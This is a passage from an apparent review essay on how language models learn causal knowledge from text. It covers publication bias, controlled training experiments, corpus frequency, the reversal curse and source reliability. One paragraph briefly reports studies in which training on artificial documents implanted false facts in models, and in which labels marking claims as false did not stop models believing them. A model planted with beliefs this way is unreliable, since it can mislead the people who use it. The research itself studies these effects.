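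*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 1,000 such cases. Each case was a written list of 20 to 100 patients, who recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale from 0 (ineffective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective).

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 (%) |
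|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5 |

The treatments included real drugs, alternative medicine and invented names such as "Glimber medicine". The models rated the invented treatments no lower than the real ones, and if anything slightly higher. Their training data can't have included success stories about Glimber medicine, so learned associations with particular drugs don't explain the ratings. A general expectation that treatments work would explain them, and a model could learn that from a literature that favours positive results. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to avoid numbers at the end of a scale would also explain them.

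Zero is also a stricter answer than the evidence requires. If four of ten patients recover with the pill and four of ten recover without it, the data are still compatible with the pill raising the recovery rate by 40 percentage points. A doctor who knew that drugs usually reach trials for a good reason could fairly give a rating a little above zero, but this does not justify an average of 75.7. Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same cases or ask the models to reason step by step. Newer models might calculate the two recovery rates.

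### Order of mention and order of events

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) had more control over their models' training text. They used a diagram of which events caused which to generate descriptions of 100 fictional events, with names like "event10". They then trained Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, on sentences about the order of events, and tested whether the models would infer causes from those sentences.

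In one version, every training sentence named the earlier event first, as in "event10 preceded event12". The smallest model then chose the true cause 92.59 percent of the time when the test sentence had the form "event10 causes event12", but only 1.85 percent of the time when it had the form "event12 is caused by event10". In another version, every training sentence named the later event first, and the scores for these two forms were 0 and 100 percent. The model had learned the order of the names in the sentence instead of the order of the events. Joshi and colleagues suspect that this tendency came from pretraining. Larger models made the same mistake, but reversing the order in as few as a tenth of the training sentences greatly reduced it.

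When the order of mention was mixed, the models committed the *post hoc* fallacy by inferring, more often than chance would predict, that the earlier event caused the later one. The largest model did so most often. All the pairs in this test really were cause and effect, so these inferences were correct, although nothing in the training sentences justified them.

Joshi and colleagues then added explicit causal statements to the training data, including denials such as "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs with no such statement, the model now tended to answer that neither event caused the other. Denials about some events can therefore make a model less likely to infer causation between others. Such denials were rare among the research headlines from r/science.

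### Simulated experiments and missing null hypotheses

Some researchers ask a language model to play the part of each participant in an experiment, then analyse its answers as if they came from people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) is about how to validate such simulations as evidence of human behaviour. A simulation could exaggerate effects because of publication bias, since most of the experiments reported in the model's training data worked. It could also exaggerate them because the model's answers vary less than people's. If its answers vary half as much, the same difference between two groups is twice as large when measured in standard deviations, and a null result can become significant.

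Many tests of these simulations could not reveal either problem. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) notes that almost all earlier work checked only whether an effect had the right direction. It tested 133 published findings for both direction and statistical significance, and counted a null result as reproduced only if the simulation also found no significant effect.

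More recently, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that models seldom suggest that an effect might be absent. They asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for research questions from 121,640 preprints. The scientists who wrote the preprints had predicted that an expected effect would be absent in 0.8 percent of the papers, and every model made such predictions far less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the scientists had predicted an absent effect, no model did.

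Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training text as one explanation. Later training could also have made the models too agreeable, but base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than models with that training. A third explanation is that the models write down only the most probable hypothesis. If the expected effect is absent in one case in a hundred, such a model will almost never propose its absence, even if it has learned the correct rate. The scientists may also have seen preliminary results before they wrote their hypotheses, which would have given them an advantage.

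### Learning about the filter from text

A corpus that contains results filtered by publication bias also contains descriptions of that bias. The FDA publishes its reviews of drug trials, and the antidepressant study shows how much the journals exaggerated. Many meta-analyses include tests for missing studies. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* reports that 74 of 100 meta-analyses in business research tested for publication bias, and that 43 percent of those found it. Journals publish some failed replications, and journalists and doctors write about false health claims. In principle, a model could learn from these sources how much to discount a typical result in each field.

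Such a model would still lack information about failures that nobody wrote down. Lee cites a finding that roughly two thirds of the null results from one set of social science experiments never became papers. Bao and colleagues add that much of what scientists know about failure stays in abandoned notebooks and laboratory conversations. Records of failure can help when developers obtain them. In a chemistry study Lee describes, adding failed reactions to the training data improved a language model's predictions of reaction products.

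AI may also be strengthening the filter against null results. Bao and colleagues found that the share of abstracts in medicine and social science with at least one null statement had been rising, but fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can't tell whether language models caused the fall. Polishing the wording doesn't seem to be enough to explain it, since the share of null statements stayed the same when they had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts.

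Lee proposes a direct test of whether models have inherited publication bias, but has not run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, show a model only what was known at the start of each trial, ask it to estimate the chance of success, and compare its estimates with the results. They would have to use trials whose results the model could not have read. A model that predicted success for 70 percent of the trials when only 50 percent succeeded would be too optimistic, either because it had not corrected for publication bias or for some other reason.

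Lee suggests comparing branches of medicine, which could help separate these explanations. The estimates from Bartoš and colleagues would allow a broader comparison. A model should exaggerate effects more in economics than in psychology if it has simply learned the published record, and about equally in both if it has a general bias toward optimism.

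## Controlled experiments on learning from recorded interventions

Nobody knows exactly which actions a web-scale corpus records, or the true effects of many of them. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a small world, deciding what causes what, and writing all the training data, as Joshi and colleagues did with their 100 fictional events. Such experiments can show what a network can learn from records of interventions, but not how much large models have learned from the web.

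### Copying an experimenter

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner could learn to experiment just from records of others' experiments. They built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen effects between them. In each system, a scripted expert first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and recorded how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action given what it had found. A neural network learned from many of these episodes to predict the expert's next action, taking no actions of its own during training.

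In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, although a confounder could make them correlate. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran the experiments as the expert would have, and when given the goal of raising E, it received close to the highest possible reward. The best action could be one not yet tried in that system. For example, if setting D to 4 had lowered E, setting it to −4 would probably raise it. The network chose the best action more often than four simpler rules did, including two that relied on correlations and one that repeated whichever earlier action had produced the highest E.

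This does not conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned the facts about each new system from its own interventions. Training had taught it only how to get and use those facts. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments, or replaced them with passive observation of the system, networks did much worse.

The network did less well on new systems when trained on 428 different causal diagrams instead of the original 1,277, and it did poorly with 195. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. Networks trained on systems with only linear effects still earned over 75 percent of the best possible reward when the effects were nonlinear.

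The reply to Pearl depends on a distinction drawn by Lampinen and colleagues: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." However, their network learned how to find out what D does, which is different from having already learned what D does. Similarly, a model trained on reports of thousands of drug trials might be able to describe how to test a new drug without being able to predict whether it works.

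### Explanations of ambiguous successes

The same researchers used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round only one of these features matters, and the player wins by picking the object that is unique in that feature. The player isn't told which feature it is, but first gets a few trials with a magic wand that changes an object's features. For example, it can make one object a different colour, then pick it up to see whether colour matters. During training, the game also supplied sentences explaining each result, and the network learned to predict both the explanations and the expert's actions. Without the explanations, it learned the game much less well.

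Explanations mattered even more in a version without the wand, where the winning object was always unique in all three features at once, so the record of choices and rewards could not show which feature counted. In later tests, different objects were unique in different features. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the uniquely shaped object, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations therefore determined what the networks learned from the record, much as the council's mention of drought could affect what a reader learns from the Murcia minutes. But this also means that a wrong explanation would have misled the network just as effectively.

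Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third feature mattered. It chose the right object far more often than chance when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they showed only actions and results.

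The researchers had picked the best of ten sets of examples for each condition, but judged them only on games with the two familiar features. Chinchilla did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, especially if texture was the missing feature. The expert always tested texture last, so those examples never included a texture test. Chinchilla is a base model, so reinforcement learning can't explain its success. Its pretraining must have prepared it to use the examples, but the test does not show whether this came from reports of experiments or from general practice in following a pattern.

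### Answering counterfactuals that nobody wrote down

A network that can only read has to get its facts from the training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether this is possible with 59,049 small structural causal models. Each has four variables, which follow the rule

V<sub>j</sub> ← b<sub>j</sub> + Σ w<sub>ij</sub> V<sub>i</sub> + U<sub>j</sub>

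where the sum runs over the variables earlier in the list, U<sub>j</sub> is a little random noise, and every b and w is −1, 0 or 1. There are ten such numbers to choose, which gives 3<sup>10</sup> models. Each model has a four-letter name.

The network received two kinds of string. A DATA string names a model, lists up to two interventions, each marked with the word DO, and gives the resulting values of the four variables in one noisy run. An INFERENCE string names a model, gives one or two observed values and up to two hypothetical interventions, and then gives the correct mean and standard deviation for every variable. Suppose that in some model V2 is V1 plus noise, and that V1 was 1.0 and V2 was 1.2. The noise must have been 0.2, so if V1 had been 3.0, V2 would have been 3.2. INFERENCE strings give such conclusions without the working.

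For 1,000 of the models, the training data contained only DATA strings, about 3,000 per model. The training data did not include the answers to counterfactual questions about these models, yet the network answered them with an average error of 0.016, against 0.017 for models with both kinds of string and 2.237 for always guessing the average. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network combined what it learned about each model from the DATA strings with a general method of calculation learned from the other models. This small-scale result is a clear counterexample to the idea that next-token training can only teach a network to repeat causal facts.

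Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models inside the network by training linear decoders to predict each b and w from its internal activity just after it had processed a model's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time, while the decoders were right between 50 and 100 percent of the time in the best layer for each number. They then altered the activity so that a decoder would output 1 instead of 0 for the effect of V1 on V2. In the example they present, the network's answers became correct for the altered model, which suggests that it was using this information to answer.

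The interventional records may not have been essential, however. In all 59,049 models, causes come earlier in the list than their effects, and no hidden variable affects two others. Someone who knew this could in principle calculate the weights from observational data alone, using ordinary regression. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did not train a comparison network on strings without interventions, so their experiment can't show how much the DO records contributed. The theorem requires a causal assumption that doesn't come from the observations, but the network could have learned one from the worked answers about the other 58,049 models.

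To show that ordinary language also records interventions, they quote a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks to ten inches. The passage does have the form of a recorded intervention, but their DATA strings, unlike the passage, are always true.

### Rules stated in words

A corpus can also describe causality in the abstract. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 67 million parameters only on short exercises, such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The exercises included no reports of actions or measurements. Each of the 175,000 examples described a chain of three to six variables, and the network was trained to predict only the final yes or no.

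One version of the training data contained only chains whose arrows all pointed forward. In another, about a quarter of the examples came from chains with some arrows reversed. The table compares the best networks trained on each version with GPT-4, which received no examples. In the first two tests, the sentences were shuffled and some arrows were reversed. The last two tests used branching diagrams, which did not appear in the training data.

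| Test | Forward chains only (% correct) | With some reversed arrows (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| 9 variables | 61 | 76 | 90 |
| 5 variables, branching | 72 | 88 | 95 |
| 12 variables, branching | 62 | 68 | 86 |

Variety in training made a large difference, as it did for the networks that copied an experimenter. The network could apply the rule to diagrams larger than any in its training text, but its accuracy fell as the diagrams grew. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the branching tests.

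The network could do this without any knowledge of causes. It could have learned the same skill from a map of one-way streets by answering whether a driver can get from one place to another. The rule is also not always true of real causes. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save it. Vashishtha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that effects never cancel out.

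Training on the exercises also improved the performance of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Corr2Cause, a test of which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29, although its accuracy rose only from 67 to 70 percent. Training on d-separation, a more complicated rule for telling from a diagram which variables are independent, raised the F1 score only to 0.20. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned to reason about diagrams from similar demonstrations across the web, but they did not test this.

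In these exercises the premises and the question always appeared together. The task is harder when a model has to draw on statements from its training. Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on sentences stating that if one fictional event had not happened, another would not have happened either, which is a standard way of explaining what "cause" means. Yet when asked how the two events were related, the smallest model identified the cause only 28.7 percent of the time, when guessing would give 33.3 percent. Versions with up to 70 billion parameters did no better than guessing. The smallest model was better at ruling causes out. After training on statements that two events happened in different places, it correctly answered 84.5 percent of the time that neither had caused the other.

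### When the correlation points the wrong way

In all these experiments, correlations were either uninformative or harmless. In real data they can be misleading, and ordinary next-token training encourages a network to use them. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, analysed strings of values from a single causal diagram without any interventions. If a consequence of a variable comes before it in the string, the best predictor uses that consequence, just as someone indoors can tell from wet umbrellas that it is raining. This lowers the training error but moves the prediction away from what the variable's causes alone imply. More data or a larger model can't solve the problem, because the proof concerns the best possible predictor. Always putting causes first doesn't solve it either, because the network is then never trained to ignore consequences.

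Arpit's remedy is to add copies of the training examples with the irrelevant values changed but the correct answer kept. These changes are interventions on the text. In a test with school mathematics problems, Arpit inserted irrelevant facts and false hints such as "The answer is 42". Training with such insertions raised accuracy on the altered problems from 60.0 to 70.6 percent.

Interventional data do not always have this effect. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xining Xun built worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden variable that raises X and lowers Y makes the two negatively correlated. Xun gave a network with 25.7 million parameters a few records from a new world and had it predict Y if X were set to each of several values. Xun counted the direction as right if the predictions clearly rose with X, reversed if they clearly fell, and flat otherwise.

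In the experiment where a larger share of interventional training data did not improve accuracy, the network could read only observational records. Its predictions responded more than twice as strongly to X when the interventional share was 100 percent as when it was zero, but still in the wrong direction. This failure is not very surprising, because the confounder was hidden and the true effect could not be worked out from those records.

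The more informative experiment compared four networks trained only on interventional examples. The networks differed mainly in the records that came with each question, in training and in the test on 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational, plus interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
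| Interventions on X only, with harder training worlds | 40 | 6 | 4 |

Four reversals are about as many as chance would produce, because even perfect inference from such noisy records would get roughly 9 percent of the directions wrong. Chance does not explain the 19 reversals with mixed records. This network had evidence of what happens when someone sets X, but its answers often matched the correlation instead. Doubling the number of interventions in the prompt from two to four did not help.

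Deleting the observational records from the prompt did help, without any further training. The network had already learned to use interventions, but the observational records stopped it from doing so. With them deleted, it got seven of nine worlds right in a small test. In a larger test, it got 31 of 37 worlds right with one observational record in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in those records with zeros also restored much of the ability, so the network was reacting more to the records' contents than to their presence.

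Training encouraged this behavior. Only a few pairs of variables in each world were confounded, so the correlation usually gave the right answer even to questions about interventions. In one run with observational prompts, the network first learned to treat setting X differently from observing it, then lost the distinction as training went on.

Larger networks gave weaker results. With 0.93 billion parameters, the network trained only on interventions was right in 14 of 50 worlds and flat in 33. The one trained on mixed records was right in 12 of the 44 worlds for which it gave readable answers. Mixed records still caused more reversals, 31.8 percent against 6 percent. Both networks had the same number of training steps as the small ones and a lower learning rate. Xun could not tell whether the settings or too little training caused the weaker results, so they are poor evidence about how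 scale affects this ability.

The score of 41 out of 50 is also less impressive than it looks, because X raised Y in every training world and a network could do well by expecting every action to raise its outcome. Xun tested this with worlds adapted from CLadder, a collection of textbook causal problems. X lowered Y in 27 of the 50 worlds, and the network that read only interventions predicted the wrong direction in 24 of these. Xun then retrained it on worlds with effects in both directions. It learned to infer the direction from the evidence in worlds like those it had trained on, but it still tended to predict positive effects in the CLadder worlds. The same retraining did not help the network that read mixed records.

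This default resembles the high ratings that chatbots gave to useless treatments in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Xun's networks learned it from entirely accurate records, because no action in them ever lowered the outcome.

### How far the results carry over to prose

The four main experiments differ most in where the network got its information about the system it was tested on.

| Study | Interventions in the training data | Information about the test system |
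|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | An expert's experiments | The network's own experiments |
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Runs marked with DO | Strings read during training |
| Vashishtha and colleagues | None | Premises in the question |
| *Evidence-Type Competition* | Answers to questions about setting X | Records in the prompt |

A language model that answers a medical question from memory has to use what it read during training, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network did. That experiment had the most favourable world of the four, since nothing was confounded, every run appeared in full, and the word DO always marked an intervention. Ordinary writing has no such marker, so readers must work out, as with the posts about ginger broth, whether the reason for acting also affected the outcome. Writers also use several names for the same drug and leave out relevant variables. Few treatments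 have 3,000 reports in the same format. Almost half of the network's training strings were worked answers that taught it how to calculate, and worked causal calculations are surely much rarer on the web.

In other ways, artificial data make learning harder than it would be from prose. A variable called V3 gives no hint of what might affect it, whereas someone who reads about a new antibiotic already knows a good deal about antibiotics. Xun's networks were trained from scratch on numbers alone, without the warning a competent medical paper would give that the observational records were confounded. The results with explanations suggest that such a warning could matter a great deal. Adding one to Xun's prompts would be an easy way to test whether the mixed-record network would then rely on the interventions.

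Measuring the value of intervention records in real text will also require careful comparisons. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (Lade, Jasti and colleagues, 2026) describes how its authors misled themselves in a study of numerical time series. Adding interventional data seemed to make a forecasting network much better at revealing which variables affected which, but about 60 percent of the advantage came simply from having more data. The rest remained only when the interventions gave a variable a new random value at every step. It disappeared when they held the variable constant, which is the standard form of intervention. Repeating the original experiment with more random seeds had not revealed either problem.

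A fair test for text would train two models on equally long corpora, both in ordinary prose, about the same invented treatments. In one corpus, people would choose treatments for reasons that also affected the outcome, and in the other, a coin flip would determine the treatment. Xun's experiment, which varied the mixture of training examples, comes closest to this, but it used numbers instead of prose, and its training worlds were always new, so the network had no particular treatments to learn about and remember.

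## How large models take up causal statements from their training text

Experimenters who train a network on records from an artificial world know every record in its training data. Researchers can study a few large models in a similar way, because the developers have published the training text and anyone can search it. They can count how often the text states a particular cause, then check whether the model gets that cause right.

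### How often the text states a cause

In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) searched the training corpora of two models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo and BLOOM. In OLMo's corpus they found 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Some of the 99 may be miscounted headings such as "Lung cancer causes: smoking, radon". On average, correct statements outnumbered incorrect ones by 12 to 1.

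The gap was much smaller in a looser search, which counted any passage where two names appeared a short distance apart with a causal verb between them. For relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, this search found 6.4 million passages in the correct order and 5.1 million in the reverse order. One passage that matched "lung cancer causes smoking" in fact listed smoking among the causes of lung cancer. Learning only which words tend to follow which would therefore give a model little help with the direction of a cause, so it has to use the grammar.

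Feng and colleagues asked the models whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X, and grouped the relations by how often the corpus stated them. OLMo was more accurate on the groups stated more often, and the rank correlation between count and accuracy was 0.87 for ConceptNet and 0.95 for CauseNet. The ordinary correlations were 0.50 and 0.38, so accuracy did not rise in proportion to the count. All four correlations were calculated from group averages, so they probably overstate how well the count predicts the answer to a single question.

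These counts are observational data. Relations that people state often also tend to be well known, and a corpus will support them in many other wordings. To isolate the effect of repetition, Feng and colleagues invented 100 relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary documents and trained OLMo further on the result. Its accuracy rose at every step. When they kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 denials, the model's confidence in the relation fell with each increase. Reversed statements also lowered it overall. Repetition evidently has an effect of its own. The procedure does not depend on whether the repeated statement is true, so a model can pick up popular errors in the same way.

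How often a causal statement appears in the training text seems to set a model's default answer, which the details of a question can override. For example, rain causes flooding, but not when the rain is light and the city has good drains. When Feng and colleagues added details like these to one set of questions, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers fell from 69 to 27 percent, while OLMo's fell only from 65 to 42 percent.

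### Removing documents and training again

Training a finished model further on text with inserted sentences still differs from pretraining. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early saved versions of OLMo 2, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of pretraining. They tested general facts and exam questions, not causal statements specifically.

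The researchers began with facts that link two names, such as France and its capital, Paris, and chose ones that the model had originally learned during that stretch of training. Replacing every document that mentioned both names (at most 4.7 percent of documents) lowered accuracy on these facts, but it stayed at least 30 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name, up to 44 percent of documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

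Nadkarni and colleagues used a keyword search to find 1,000 relevant documents for each exam question. They removed documents for questions the model had originally learned in that stretch, and added documents for questions it had originally learned later. The table shows the percentage of questions the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would score 25 to 28 percent.

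| Test | Original text | Documents removed | Original text (later questions) | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

The training text clearly affected which questions the model answered correctly, but no single set of documents accounted for all of its correct answers. The model may have learned some facts earlier in training or combined information from several documents. The searches were also imprecise. Depending on the test and the search method, GPT-5 classified only 10 to 61 percent of the sampled matches as containing enough information to answer the question.

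*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) found no benefit from having causal sentences in the pretraining data. The study gave seven models conclusions from medical abstracts and asked whether each one claimed a direct cause, a possible cause, a correlation or no relationship. Six of the models had the older abstracts in their pretraining data, but their accuracy on these differed by less than 1.5 percentage points from their accuracy on new ones. This is weak evidence against learning from text, because the six models scored about 25 percent or less, no better than guessing, and so had almost no skill at the task for familiarity to improve. The task also tested whether models could classify a given sentence, which doesn't require remembering what causes what.

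### Facts learned in one direction

A model can learn a statement and still be unable to use it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives an example in which a model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Larger models had the same problem. One proposed explanation is that learning to predict the mother's name from the son's changes how the model processes "Tom Cruise" but not how it processes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

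A reader who reverses a causal sentence has to keep the same cause. "Smoking causes lung cancer" implies that lung cancer is caused by smoking, but not that lung cancer causes smoking. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes more generally that swapping two names does not always give a valid reversal. The reversal curse could matter in diagnosis, because a doctor whose patient has a rash has to work back from the rash to the drug, while a drug leaflet starts with the drug and lists its side effects.

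*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the reversal curse arose because models had learned to predict text from left to right, not because they misunderstood inverse relations. Training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions. Large corpora probably state most well-known causes in both orders, so the curse should mainly affect obscure ones, such as a side effect that only one leaflet mentions.

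### Combining facts from different documents

One patient's story is very little evidence of how often a drug works, but thousands of faithfully reported stories may be good evidence. To learn from them, a model has to draw a conclusion that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can do this. In one experiment, a model trained on the results of individual coin flips could then identify whether the coin was biased.

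Models can also sometimes act on what they have read. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements about fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. Models can also describe behaviour they have learned. In a later experiment, a model trained to make risky choices could describe itself as risky.

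These abilities are unreliable. Joshi and colleagues trained models on statements about what would have happened otherwise, and the models did no better than chance at identifying causes from them. *Latent learning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Lampinen and colleagues argue there that ordinary training often fails to store information in a form that helps with tasks it wasn't relevant to during training. A model can use such information much more flexibly if the system retrieves the original document and puts it in the prompt, where the model can reason about it directly. The researchers compare this to episodic memory, a person's memory of particular experiences. They stress that models do generalise from ordinary training in many other ways.

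A model that read about a drug trial during pretraining may be unable to apply the result to an unusual patient, yet do so easily when the report is in its prompt. A wrong answer doesn't show that the report was missing from the corpus or that the model learned nothing from it.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

Pretraining favours claims that appear often, so a model needs some way to give a careful trial more weight than a popular rumour. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers that used them. For example, the training text might define "xyz" as Cleopatra and separately include a question about what xyz did.

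Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which named its source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions from the second never did. In the next stage, the model read new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers to show which were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the reliable source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It was larger in bigger models and became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

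The model had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used one kind more when answering questions. In another version, the sources were only mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. If one source was reliable enough, the model relied more on its false definitions than on true ones from the less reliable source, even though the training data included answers that showed which were true.

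When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one, but that would not explain why it did best with the new source.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that a model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of the evidence in its training data. But that evidence consists of other text. If a hundred websites copy the same folk remedy from each other, the content of each site predicts what the others contain, so a model could learn to treat the whole group as reliable unless its training data also includes enough accurate reports about the remedy.

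### Documents marked as false

Readers can discount a claim that is labelled as false, but models often fail to do this in training. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models came to believe a claim after further training on documents that flagged it as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found something similar with artificial documents written to implant false facts. A Llama model rated many of these documents as very likely to be machine-written, yet it still changed its beliefs after training on them.

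The way training works may explain this. Suppose a retracted paper has the word "retracted" at the top, followed by ten pages on how a vaccine harms children. The model gets better at predicting those pages by learning what they claim, whether or not it takes account of the first word. Another explanation, from a comment in a forum discussion of *Negation Neglect*, is that people online dismiss all sorts of things as "fake news", so a model may do better in pretraining if it doesn't take such labels at face value.

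The way a false document is labeled seems to affect how much a model believes it. In an informal experiment described in *gabeorosan's shortform*, a forum user found that the sentence "The document below is false" did little to reduce models' belief in the document. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced belief significantly more. This would help models learn from ordinary corpora, where novels usually come with an author's name and debunkings often quote an expert.

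The denials in the experiment by Feng and colleagues also worked, perhaps because each one put the word "not" inside the causal statement. A model trained to predict "X does not cause Y" has to learn the denial along with the claim. All of these experiments further trained existing models, so they don't show how strongly such labels affect a model during pretraining.

### Knowing a cause but not how common it is

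A model can correctly state that excess weight contributes to diabetes and still estimate poorly how common diabetes is among people of a given age and weight. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tests models on such frequencies with 169 tasks based on ten sets of American statistics, on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. In one task, the model has to estimate how likely it is that a person of a given age has ever used marijuana.

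The benchmark compares a model's probabilities with the real ones and adds up the differences, giving more weight to larger groups of people. If D is the total for the model and D₀ the total for a baseline with no knowledge of the frequencies, such as one that treats all answers as equally likely, then:

score = 100 × (1 − D/D₀), or 0 if this is negative

When the researchers asked for probabilities directly, the best open models scored an average of 41 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions that combined two to five. When they instead used the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer, the best averages were 22 and 17.

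OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, did better than the open models on a selection of 63 tasks. But answering each question with the national average for every group would have scored 46 on those tasks. On a scale that started at 46, all the models would score close to zero. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

The researchers use these results to question whether models can be relied on for causal answers. They argue that even correct causal assumptions do not determine effects without the right frequencies. For example, a diagram with a single arrow from a drug to recovery is consistent with both a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and one that cures almost everyone. So if a model's frequencies differ from the real ones, its answers about interventions or counterfactuals are not guaranteed to be correct.

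Wrong frequencies can even make a beneficial treatment look harmful. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in mild cases and lowers it by 20 in severe ones. If a fifth of cases are severe, giving it to everyone raises the overall rate by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. A model that encoded both effects correctly but overestimated the share of severe cases at half would predict a fall of 5 points.

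The answers can still be right without a guarantee. A small error in the frequencies often causes only a small error in the effect, and many questions are only about whether an effect exists. The researchers did not test the models' causal knowledge. Most importantly, their result concerns effects that someone has to calculate from a diagram and observational frequencies. A trial report can state an effect outright, and a model that has memorized it can reproduce it without information on how common the treatment or the disease is. The model needs those frequencies when it applies the result to people who differ from the patients in the trial.

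## Recalling causal facts and deriving them from premises

A model can answer "does altitude affect temperature?" from memory, because many books state that air gets colder higher up. This is knowledge-based causal reasoning. The model can't remember whether gwet affects plim, because both words are invented, so it has to work out the answer from a question that states what affects what and gives the probabilities. This is formal causal reasoning, in which the answer doesn't depend on what the variables stand for. Testing the two separately helps show how far language models just repeat causal facts from their training text.

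### Working out an answer

Suppose that zory affects both gwet and plim, that gwet affects plim, and that the three have no other common causes. Zory is present in half of cases. Gwet is present in 80 percent of cases with zory and 20 percent of cases without it. The table gives the chance of plim in each situation.

| | With gwet | Without gwet |
|---|---|---|
| With zory | 70% | 80% |
| Without zory | 10% | 20% |

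Would bringing about gwet make plim more likely? To answer, one first looks for back-door paths, which are routes between the action and the outcome that begin with an arrow pointing into the action. The only one here is gwet ← zory → plim. Next, one looks for variables that block every such path and that the action does not itself affect. Zory meets both conditions, so one can use the formula that corrected for drought in Murcia, known as back-door adjustment. It weights each row of the table by how common that row is overall:

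P(plim | do(gwet)) = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent

P(plim | do(no gwet)) = 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent

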